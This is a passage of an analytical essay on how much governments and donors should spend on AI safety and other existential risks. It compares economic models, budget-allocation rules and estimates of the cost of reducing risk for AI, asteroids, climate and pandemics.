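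The ratio of 8,000 is out of date, and it compares one country's military spending with worldwide spending on AI safety. Using the $656 million that donors and government institutes spent in 2025 lowers the ratio to about 1,200 and raises the implied AI risk to 0.007 percent. The superforecasters' estimate is more than 300 times higher than that, so the argument still holds.

But a ratio can't show which of two budgets is wrong, and a government could also bring its spending into line with the risks by cutting military spending. An earlier version of the letter, *A better “Statement on AI Risk?”*, attributes the gap to habit, since budgets stayed the same while invasion became less likely and AI more dangerous. If that is right, the military budget is probably too large, and a government that used it as a yardstick for AI would set that budget too high as well.

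### Whether there is anything to buy

One reader of the letter replied that armies know how to spend money well, by buying more of what they have and developing better weapons, but nobody knows how to buy AI safety. Another called the letter's opening claim a non sequitur, arguing that spending on two problems should not necessarily be proportional to their sizes.

Lee answers by imagining an army whose enemies have built swarms of drones that can cheaply destroy its tanks and ships. Every defence fails in testing, and the experts disagree about what to try next. Lee thinks that the army should keep spending about as much as before and explore every idea, and that few people would tell it to cut its budget a hundredfold because it has no proven defence.

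Lee also considers a hypothetical case in which there is a 50 percent chance that money reduces AI risk about as well as it reduces military risk, and a 50 percent chance that it does nothing. On average, a dollar spent on AI risk would then be half as effective as one spent on military risk. That could justify spending half as much on AI risk, but not thousands of times less.

The calculation is sound, but the 50 percent is a guess, and the imaginary army has engineers, test ranges and suppliers that can turn money into attempts. When a reader pressed for concrete plans, Lee suggested three main ways governments could use the money: paying AI companies to secure their networks and adopt promising but expensive safety methods, giving research grants to universities, and saving a reserve to compensate workers and businesses if AI systems had to be shut down suddenly. These proposals are concrete,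 but Lee doesn't estimate how much any of them would reduce the risk.

### The rule for dividing a budget

Suppose a government divides a fixed budget among several separate dangers. For each danger, let L be the loss it would cause and R(x) its probability after the government spends x dollars on it. The government wants to minimize the total expected loss, which is the sum of L × R(x) over all the dangers.

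If an extra dollar for pandemics would avert more expected loss than the last dollar spent on asteroids, the government should move a dollar from asteroids to pandemics. It should keep moving money until no such move helps. At that point −L × R′(x), the expected loss that the next dollar averts, is the same for every danger that receives money. This rule determines how to divide a budget, but not how large the budget should be, which Jones's model addresses.

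The size of a risk affects how much to spend on it only through the shape of R, the risk that remains after spending. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of the original risk. Then R(x) = r(1 − k ln x), where r is the original risk, k measures tractability, and x is spending in multiples of a small starting budget. The next dollar averts an expected loss proportional to L × r × k / x, where L is the harm if the catastrophe happens. For that to be equal across dangers, x must be proportional to L × r × k. If the dangers are equally harmful and equally tractable, spending is proportional to risk.

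When dangers respond to money in the same way, only logarithmic returns make it best to spend in proportion to risk at every budget size. If 1 percent more money always removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, spending should instead be proportional to the risk that remains after the money is spent. Lee makes a similar assumption in a footnote, that 10 percent more money would cut military risk and AI risk by similar percentages.

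Suppose a donor has $110 million to spend on two equally harmful dangers, one with a 10 percent chance of happening and one with a 1 percent chance. Each doubling of the money spent on a danger removes a tenth of its original risk, which is 1 percentage point for the more likely danger and 0.1 for the less likely one. The best split is then proportional to risk, $100 million and $10 million, because another $1 million would remove about 0.014 percentage points from either danger. If the more likely danger is ten times harder to reduce, a doubling removes 0.1 percentage points from each, and each should get $55 million.

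| Assumption | 10% danger | 1% danger |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns, equally tractable | $100M | $10M |
| Logarithmic returns, larger danger 10 times harder | $55M | $55M |
| Logarithmic returns, larger danger 100 times harder | $10M | $100M |
| Square-root returns, equally tractable | $109M | $1M |
| Constant returns, equally tractable | $110M | $0 |

With square-root returns, spending has to quadruple to achieve twice as much. Marginal returns fall more slowly than in the logarithmic case, so the larger risk gets more than a proportional share of the budget.

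The best evidence for logarithmic returns comes from research. Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending on finding them has grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern, though other causes may contribute. He calls this a law only in the loose sense of Moore's law, and expects it to fail at the very start and very end of a field. One study he cites found square-root growth in young fields, though it measured progress by counting leading researchers, which may be a poor measure. If AI safety is still a young field, the argument for giving it at least a proportional share is stronger.

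Some work doesn't follow the usual pattern of diminishing returns. When COVID-19 appeared, raising the world's vaccine budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could have paid to vaccinate billions of people.

Differences in tractability can justify spending far out of proportion to risk, but these differences are probably smaller than people often assume. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* considers a hypothetical cause that is 300 times larger than another but may also be 100 times less tractable, and so should get only three times as much money. The essay argues that such a large difference in tractability is a very strong claim, which requires that the smaller problem is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the larger problem.

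Arithmetic supports the essay. If doubling spending normally solves a tenth of a problem, solving a tenth of a problem 100 times harder takes 100 doublings. Thirty doublings alone would turn $1 million into more than $1,000 trillion, several times the world's annual output. More money would therefore do almost nothing to solve a problem 100 times less tractable than normal.

The rule gives a wide range of answers when applied to the belief-consistency letter. If AI risk and military risk are equally tractable, the superforecasters' 2.1 percent for AI and Lee's 8 percent for military risk imply that AI safety should get about $210 billion a year. A budget of $656 million would be right only if AI risk were more than 300 times less tractable than military risk. The reader who doubted that anyone could buy AI safety was in effect claiming that there is no feasible plan, one of the essay's three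 exceptions.

The answer then depends on how likely the money is to help. If there is a 50 percent chance that it works as well as military spending, the figure is about $105 billion. If the chance is 1 percent, the figure is about $2.1 billion, not far above the $1.85 billion that AI safety may receive in 2026. So Lee's argument is strong against the 2025 budgets but weaker against the 2026 ones, at least for people who are very pessimistic about the research. These calculations all assume that the military budget is about right.

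### Why large catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

The rule above treats the loss from each danger as fixed. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this assumption fails when the dangers, or the programmes against them, are large compared with the whole economy. It can then be right to avert some catastrophes and accept others, even if averting any one of them alone would be worth the cost.

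In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a known date, and each would halve people's consumption. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both now and at that date. Welfare at each date is −1 divided by consumption, so losing a given amount of consumption reduces welfare more when people are poorer.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
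|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting just one of the catastrophes gives the best result, even though each project looks worthwhile on its own. People would give up as much as 40 percent of consumption to avert one catastrophe, and each project costs 35 percent. But after giving up 40 percent for the first project, they would sacrifice only 33 percent of what they have left to avert the second catastrophe, which is less than the 35 percent it costs.

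For the general case, the two economists convert each project's benefit and cost into changes in welfare, B and K. Benefits add across projects and costs multiply, so the best set of projects has the highest value of (1 + the sum of the Bs) divided by the product of the (1 + K)s. Once a society has decided to avert catastrophe 1, averting catastrophe 2 is worthwhile only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁, which is a stricter test than the usual one, that the benefit exceed the cost.

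Starting with the worst danger and working down the list can therefore give the wrong answer. In one of their examples, averting the largest of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Averting either of the other two costs a fifth of consumption and is worth three eighths. If society could avert only one, it should choose the largest, which scores 1.33 on the formula. But the best choice overall is to avert only the two smaller ones, which scores 1.41, compared with 1.37 for averting all three.

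Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real dangers, using figures they call rough: a mega-virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting each one is worth more than it costs, and averting all seven would take about 16 percent of consumption every year. But the best choice depends on risk aversion, meaning how much more a loss hurts people who are already poor. At a moderate level, society should avert everything except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. At a higher level, it should avert climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but severe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

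AI is not one of the seven dangers. The benefit needed to justify a project rises with the total benefit of all the other projects under way, but this effect is probably small for decisions about the next $100 million, because today's programmes probably remove only a small part of the total danger. It would matter much more if governments considered spending several percent of national income on catastrophic risks.

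Extinction is different because it can happen only once. Humanity has to survive every danger to avoid it, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each one. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with a 4 percent chance of surviving one danger and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9 percent is better than raising the second to 80 percent, because the overall chance becomes 3.6 percent instead of 3.2 percent. Money should therefore go first to the dangers that humanity is least likely to survive, if they respond equally well to spending. The difference is minor at the levels of risk that most people estimate. On Ord's figures, removing 0.01 percentage points of AI risk is worth about 11 percent more than removing 0.01 points of nuclear risk.

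Elga and colleagues asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three dangers, and told them the odds and the effect of the money. The participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. The experiment kept the effect of each additional dollar constant, which favours concentrated spending. With diminishing returns, an even split would be less of a mistake. The result is still a reason for caution about the forecasting tournament's budget splits, which also rested on judgement.

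*High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, argues that, contrary to most people's intuition, reducing risk is less valuable when the overall level of risk is high. In a simple model, if humanity faces a 1 in 6 chance of extinction every century, forever, it can expect to survive five more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to six. If the chance is 1 in 100, removing this century's risk raises the expectation from 99 centuries to 100, also a gain of one. A higher estimate of risk would then be no reason for a larger total budget. The argument is much weaker if the danger is temporary, because surviving this century would then secure a long future.

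### When others pay, or the remedy is cheap

Protection from worldwide dangers is a public good, so a government should decide whether to spend more based on what the whole world already spends. If the best worldwide budget for a danger is $100 million and other countries already provide $90 million, a government has reason to add at most $10 million, however large the danger is. One country's budget can therefore reasonably be small relative to the risk. This is a poor defence of low spending on AI, because the British, American and EU bodies together spent only about $110 million in 2025.

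A small budget can also be right if the best remedy costs governments little. Delaying the most powerful AI systems, for example, would mostly require laws and agreements. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a delay would give researchers more time to make such systems safe, but would also prolong other dangers that advanced AI might help remove. It concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI risk is high compared with all other risks combined.

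Ord's estimates attribute more than half of total existential risk to AI, which favours delaying it. The superforecasters attribute to AI 0.38 percentage points of a 1 percent chance of extinction, so delay could increase the total risk. Delay would also deprive people of whatever benefits AI would have brought in the meantime, a loss that no safety budget includes.

### How much money a field can absorb

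A field's absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend in a year before extra money starts to achieve much less. The limit may come from a shortage of trained people, organisations able to manage them, or projects worth funding. NASA could spend about $300 million a year on planetary defense because most of it went to a telescope that experienced engineers knew how to build. AI safety has fewer things of that kind to buy, although computing for experiments is one.

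Suppose that in the $110 million example the field working on the larger danger can use only $40 million this year. The donor could give the remaining $70 million to the smaller danger, but the seventieth million would remove only about a seventh as much risk as the tenth. Giving the smaller danger $10 million and saving $60 million is better if the field working on the larger danger will soon be able to use the money and the catastrophe doesn't happen first.

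Donors can also use some of the money to increase the field's capacity to spend it well, by training researchers or starting new organisations. A shortage of good projects is then a reason to spend differently this year, but not much of a guide to how much spending the danger warrants over ten years. Nobody can measure this capacity reliably, and Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026 alone already exceed PierreChuzeville's estimate of it for 2028.

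### Work that has to start early

The rule for dividing a budget doesn't account for when the money arrives. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, all else being equal, early work is worth more, and so is work on dangers that might arrive early. This is because nobody knows when each danger will come, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these problems later.

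Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives in five years, after the world has spent $5 billion on safety, and a 90 percent chance that it arrives in thirty years, after $100 billion. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the chance of each case divided by the total spent by then, which is 0.02 for the early case and 0.009 for the late one. A dollar that helps only in the early case is therefore worth more than twice as much as one that helps only in the late case, although the late case is nine times as likely. The author's summary of *Allocating risk mitigation across time* applies the same argument to AI and concludes that people may be investing too little in preparing for AI to arrive early.

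Some research also has to be done in sequence, so hiring more people at the last minute can't speed it up. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives this as a reason to start early, but with less confidence than the other considerations it discusses. It is unclear how many years ahead such research needs to start. Spending early is also risky, because researchers may study the wrong problem before anyone knows what the dangerous systems will look like.

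### When the spender creates the danger

Companies build AI and scientists make dangerous viruses, but nobody causes an asteroid impact, so the question is partly who should pay. Harris (2018), in *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance*, describes a researcher creating a virus more dangerous than any in nature. The researcher would feel terrible about an accident that killed five people, but can't feel proportionally worse about one that killed hundreds of millions, and so will probably take too little care.

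Compulsory insurance would charge laboratories for that danger. If a laboratory has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing 10 million deaths, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. If each death is valued at $10 million, a fair premium is $100 million a year, and a laboratory whose work is worth less than that would stop. The government could then keep its safety budget small without ignoring the risk. But no insurer could cover the $100 trillion cost of such an accident, and nobody could claim after an extinction. Insurance therefore suits AI accidents of moderate size much better than the catastrophes that worry Ord.

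Money meant for safety can also add to the danger. One reader of the belief-consistency letter objected that extra spending on AI would mainly speed up its development. Lee replies that safety spending is tiny compared with the $200 billion to $600 billion or more spent on making AI more powerful. Adding $1 billion to each would multiply safety spending several times but raise spending on more powerful AI by half a percent at most.

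This answers the worry that governments would fund both kinds of work, but not the worry that safety research itself makes AI more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback also made language models easier to sell. A funder who takes the second worry seriously should prefer safety work with little commercial value, even if other projects look more productive per dollar.

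## Economic models of how much to spend on AI risk

Economists estimate how large a safety budget should be by asking how much income people would give up for a smaller chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Their estimates range from about 1 percent of GDP a year to most of what people consume, and even the lowest is hundreds of times what the world spends on AI safety. The estimates depend on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The best-known model also compares ten years of benefits with one year of costs, which makes its yearly figures too high.

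### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical American who divides income between consumption and making AI safer. This person is selfish and places no value on future generations. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, when either a catastrophe kills everyone or people live out the rest of their lives.

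Let c be consumption, x safety spending, δ(x) the chance of extinction, V the value of life after the danger has passed, and β a discount for the wait. The person chooses x to maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where u(c) is the enjoyment that consumption brings. At the best x, a dollar does equal good in either use, so u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

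The left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption, where s is the share of income spent on safety. On the right, η is the effectiveness of spending (the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent), δ is the risk, and v is the value of future life relative to consumption.

Jones chooses a cautious value for each. He values an American life at $10 million, about 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000, which makes v 180. He sets the risk at 1 percent, well below the 5 percent median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. He sets η at 0.01, so a 1 percent increase in spending would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, or about $560 billion a year for the United States.

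### The simulations

This product is only a rough guide, because effectiveness, risk and consumption all change as spending rises. In the full model, Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that each further dollar removes less than the one before. His baseline is a 1 percent risk, half of it removable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75 percent. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

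| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

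Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP. In 33.1 percent of runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In 65.1 percent it was at least 1 percent of GDP, so the best choice was nearly always to spend either a great deal or nothing. Allowing risks of up to 10 percent raised the average to 20.7 percent of GDP and cut the share of runs where the best amount was zero to 12.8 percent.

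Jones drew the effectiveness of spending evenly from almost nothing to almost complete success, but has no data showing that those values are equally likely. These percentages are therefore not the probability that large spending is right. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he could not give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Ten years of benefits, one year of costs

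The spending in Jones's baseline result costs more than it is worth at his own value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person, and lowers the risk of death from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of the cost.

The mismatch arises because the model counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but divides the value of life by one year's consumption. Dividing by ten years' consumption lowers v from 180 to 18. The low case then falls to 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or about $56 billion, which is still 85 times the $656 million that donors and government institutes worldwide gave to AI safety in 2025.

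With this correction, optimal spending in the baseline case falls to zero. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would buy a quarter-percentage-point reduction in risk worth $25,000. The first dollars return more than the average, but still only about 40 cents each. By a rough calculation, the correction also cuts the share of simulated cases with any spending from 67 percent to about 15 percent.

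This applies to the March 2025 draft, and Jones repeats the 1 percent conclusion in the abstract of the published chapter. The conclusion could still be right, but only if spending is more effective than his baseline assumes.

### The comparison with COVID-19

Jones also compares AI risk with the pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

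If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk of death is worth $30,000, or about 35 percent of GDP per person. Jones and two co-authors estimated in 2020 that society would pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid the COVID-19 pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent. Americans gave up much less than that, but they did not avoid the pandemic, which killed 1.3 million of them.

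Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. The 4 percent was roughly a single year's loss, which is equivalent to 0.4 percent a year over a decade, or about $124 billion. That is close to the $100 billion that Jones, in an August 2025 talk, called straightforward to justify.

The 4 percent was also mostly lost output, because people stayed home and businesses closed. Safety spending in the model likewise includes any consumption people give up, including the benefits lost if companies developed AI more slowly. A government could therefore follow Jones's advice partly through regulation, and its safety budget would show only part of the cost.

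### Paying to remove the risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to be certain of avoiding an AI catastrophe. They compare a future in which AI remains safe with one in which it may kill everyone, and find the share of consumption that people in the safe future could give up every year, forever, and still be as well off as in the risky one.

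Suppose AI speeds economic growth to 30 percent a year, a planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30 percent growth consumption would return to today's level within seven years. With 5 percent growth, the planner would still give up 71 percent.

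Growiec and Prettner also report that the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption even on odds as low as LeCun's. That figure is too high. Their calculation uses a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 percent chance of extinction fifty years later, but both apply only if AI has already taken over. They illustrate LeCun's view with a 0.5 percent chance of takeover. Accounting for that chance makes the risk 200 times smaller, and the payment would shrink by a similar factor, to roughly 0.1 percent of consumption.

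Their results also depend on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. Under the assumptions above, the planner would accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction for 30 percent growth. If the value falls faster, as most of the estimates they cite suggest, the planner would accept only a 0.28 percent chance. In that case the better policy might be not to build the technology, and a larger safety budget would be a poor substitute for that.

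The two economists conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. Their calculation gives the most that people should pay for complete protection, which is not available. It shows how much is at stake, but a government can't use it to choose between spending $1 billion and $1 trillion, because it includes no estimate of what either sum would achieve.

### A cost-benefit case for several dangers

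In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start with a list of programmes and ask whether their benefits exceed their costs. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, and his 5 percent estimate for a full-scale nuclear war, they put the total risk at about 17 percent over a century, or 1.85 percent per decade. This gives an American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

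The proposed programmes would cost the United States about $320 billion over a decade, rounded up to $400 billion. Most of it would go to biodefense, including a $122 billion network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Nuclear risk and AI would get at most $10 billion each.

1. They assume the programmes cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. That prevents about 181,500 expected American deaths.
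3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a central value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. They also point out that a programme too expensive for one country, such as $1 trillion for 0.1 points, can be worthwhile if several countries share the cost.

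To defend the 0.1 percentage points, they ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds that match everything now known about ours, and claim that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. On their cautious values the programmes break even at one world in 1,600, which leaves little room for error. The $10 billion for AI would break even at one world in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley's figure for AI is therefore up to $1 billion a year, while 1 percent of American GDP is about 300 times as much. Donors alone may give more than $1 billion in 2026. Shulman and Thornley were estimating the cost of known programmes, not the best possible budget. Their argument is good evidence that governments should spend more than they do, but it does not support Jones's sums.

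### Counting people abroad

In Jones's model, the typical American cares only about himself, but rich countries spend public money to save strangers' lives. An extension of the model uses foreign aid budgets to measure how much people care about foreigners. People in this version divide their income between their own consumption, aid and AI safety. Safer AI would protect all 8 billion people, so even mild concern for foreigners raises the best share of GDP to spend on AI safety from 1.8 percent to 4 percent.

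For the total to rise this much, Americans would have to value a foreign life at roughly $500,000. If they valued one at only the $5,000 or so that it costs GiveWell's recommended charities to save a life, counting foreigners would raise the best share from 1.8 percent to about 1.82 percent. The doubling therefore depends on treating aid budgets as evidence that Americans value foreign lives at far more than $5,000. The extension also starts from the 1.8 percent figure, so it has the same problem with units.

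### Chevalier's objections

Chevalier accepts Jones's main point that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but she questions whether his benchmarks measure what people would actually pay.

Neither road accidents nor COVID-19 threatened everyone at once, and people may not value the loss of humanity as the sum of all individual lives. If they value it at half the sum, the best share to spend falls by half. This objection is weaker against the model itself, because a selfish person loses the same life whether or not everyone else dies too. It matters more for governments, which must judge how much weight to give the end of a whole society. People who care about future generations would value humanity's loss at more than the sum.

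Chevalier's second objection is that a country can't keep the benefit of its spending to itself. People who stayed home during the pandemic protected themselves most, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. Safer AI, like asteroid defense, protects everyone. If the United States provided a quarter of the world's safety spending, a 1 percent increase in American spending would raise the total by a quarter of a percent. Effectiveness would be 0.0025 instead of 0.01, and the best share to spend, for a government that counts only the benefit to its own citizens, would be a quarter as large.

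Chevalier worries that if the United States accepted costly limits on AI, countries with more to gain from quick growth would race ahead and take greater risks. Jones told Gilson that companies face a similar problem, since each can tell itself that slowing down alone would change nothing. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips that could pay for safety research.

Chevalier's third objection is that actual spending on shared dangers is far below his benchmark, since her asteroid calculation implied a value per life only a tenth of his. She also doubts that the public could judge whether spending on AI is adequate, because the probability of disaster is so uncertain. In 2025 she noted that the government was maintaining its planetary defense budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

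The table applies the last two objections to the low case, each row building on the one above.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP | American spending a year |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's low case | 1.8% | $560B |
| Benefits and costs both cover ten years | 0.18% | $56B |
| The United States provides a quarter of world spending | 0.045% | $14B |
| Lives count for a tenth as much, as with asteroids | 0.0045% | $1.4B |

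The last row is about 25 times the $55 million that Congress set aside for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026. But that figure assumes that low asteroid spending reflects what people want. If Congress spends little because voters struggle with small probabilities, the third objection is a prediction of what governments will do and doesn't justify a lower target.

### How much risk a dollar removes

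All these results depend on an assumption about how effective the spending is. Jones calls his η of 0.01 plausible, Shulman and Thornley say the same of their figure of one world in 1,000, and Growiec and Prettner assume complete success. None of them cites a case in which spending measurably reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The assumed costs of reducing risk also differ widely. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, reduces risk by 0.25 percentage points. At Shulman and Thornley's rate, the same reduction would cost about $1.2 trillion. The next table gives the best yearly American budget at several costs of reducing risk, counting both benefits and spending over ten years. It keeps Jones's 1 percent risk, half of which can be removed, and values each of 340 million American lives at his benchmark of $7.5 million, discounted by 1 percent a year.

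| Cost of removing the first 0.25 points | Best yearly budget | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $31 trillion (Jones's baseline) | $0 | 0% |
| $3.1 trillion | $420B | 1.4% |
| $1.2 trillion (Shulman and Thornley's rate) | $330B | 1.1% |
| $310 billion | $145B | 0.5% |
| $31 billion | $25B | 0.1% |

At Shulman and Thornley's rate, the best budget is close to the 1 percent of GDP that Jones recommends. Applying their rate to AI is questionable, though, because it comes from a package that is mostly biodefense. The best budget also falls when safety is very cheap, because a modest sum then removes nearly all the risk that money can remove. It is zero if the first 0.25 points cost more than about $8 trillion. At every cost between $31 billion and that threshold, the best budget is far more than the United States spends now, so the case for spending more is stronger than the case for any particular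 budget.

All of these models assume that spending never increases the risk. A reader of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* doubted this, noting that many people who work on AI safety accuse one another of making the danger worse, and feared that $100 billion a year would do more harm than good. If money has a 60 percent chance of reducing risk and a 40 percent chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected effect is a fifth of what the models assume, and the best budget in the table's second row drops from $420 billion to zero.

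## Estimates of the cost of reducing existential risk

Published estimates of the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) range from about $2 million to about $2,000 trillion. Estimates for AI safety are at the low end, and those for asteroid defense and biosecurity are at the high end. Each estimate depends on a guess about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

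### From basis points to lives

If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, removing one basis point of risk prevents 800,000 expected deaths. At $100 million per basis point, that is $125 per death prevented.

| Cost per basis point | Cost per expected death prevented | Benchmark at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100M | $125 | |
| $4B | $5,000 | Charities that GiveWell recommends |
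| $8T | $10M | Value of a statistical life that Jones uses |

This conversion ignores future generations, but it also makes the spending look more cost-effective than it is. Some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dystopia, would leave people alive. A catastrophe in 2090 would mostly kill people not yet born, because many of today's 8 billion people will have died of other causes by then.

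Funders want to know the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) so that they can compare dangers. In *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a thread on an effective altruism forum, a researcher called Linch applies such a price to asteroids. Ord's figures put the existential risk from asteroids over a century at a hundredth of a basis point. If a funder can remove a basis point of risk elsewhere for $100 million, eliminating the whole asteroid risk is worth only $1 million. NASA's new telescope costs 1,200 times as much, so its justification has to come from helping to prevent smaller impacts.

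Several figures that circulate as the cost of reducing existential risk by a basis point are really the most that somebody would be willing to pay for it, which can be much higher. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, the forecaster NunoSempere (2026) gives the example of good headphones, which were worth at least $6,000 to him, though he would not pay that much because excellent ones cost under $500. Similarly, a basis point may be worth billions of dollars, but a funder who can get one for $30 million should not pay billions.

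### Asteroids and climate

Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) used asteroid defense to show how such an estimate works. He multiplied the chance of an extinction-level impact by the share of that risk a defense system would remove, and by the years of life that extinction would eliminate. Later writers reused two of his assumptions, that the system would work half the time and that a population of 10 billion would otherwise last 1.6 million years.

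*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the cost at about $2.50 per year of life saved. On the paper's population figures, reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth 1.6 trillion years of life, so the cost is $4 trillion per basis point, or $5 million for each death prevented among people now alive. The cost per year of life looks low only because nearly all the beneficiaries are unborn.

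Millett and Snyder-Beattie also give the cost of the asteroid system as $1 billion, which is hard to reconcile with $2.50 per year of life. If such impacts come once in 100 million years, halving the risk for a century saves 8 billion expected years of life. A $1 billion system would then cost 12 cents per year of life, and a $20 billion system would cost $2.50.

AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) uses similar inputs, with a budget of $250 million a year until 2100. Its result of $58.1 billion per basis point is an annual cost, which comes to $5 trillion over the 86 years.

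The estimated cost depends more on how the danger is defined than on the budget. Chevalier estimates that impacts that might bring down civilisation occur once in 700,000 years, 143 times as often as extinction-level ones. She guesses that $3 billion has halved the risk from the more frequent impacts for ten years, which implies a cost of about $42 billion per basis point reduction in the risk of collapse. In *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, Newberry allows for both definitions by estimating the value of detection twice, once with a risk of extinction and once with only a catastrophic loss of life.

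AI Impacts estimated that solar geoengineering would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, or roughly $100 billion to $1 trillion per basis point of risk reduction over the whole period. It assumed a benefit of 0.88 basis points, nearly all of a 0.01 percent chance that climate change ends civilisation. That figure comes from a calculation about cutting emissions, and AI Impacts assumed that geoengineering would do as well. Geoengineering also carries dangers of its own, and Segall and Margetts expect tools of this kind to cost tens of billions of dollars a year, which would push the cost per basis point above $1 trillion.

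### Engineered and natural diseases

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated, based on World Bank figures, that it would cost $250 billion to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. The World Bank expected such systems to prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie guessed that they would remove only 1 percent of the extinction risk, because anyone trying to end humanity would design a disease to defeat medicine.

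They estimated the extinction risk in three ways:

- **A survey.** At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05 percent for a natural one.
- **Laboratory research.** An American risk assessment implies a 0.016 to 0.8 percent chance each year that work on dangerous viruses starts a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential, a number they call somewhat arbitrary.
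- **Past attacks and wars.** Terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons become about three times rarer each time the death toll rises tenfold. They extended this pattern to attacks that kill 5 billion people and assumed that a tenth of those would end in extinction. A similar calculation for wars gave a lower risk.

The estimated cost of saving a year of life is $0.125 to $5 based on the survey, $18 to $50 based on past attacks and wars, and $31 to $1,600 based on laboratory research. The paper concludes that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times more cost-effective than ordinary biosecurity.

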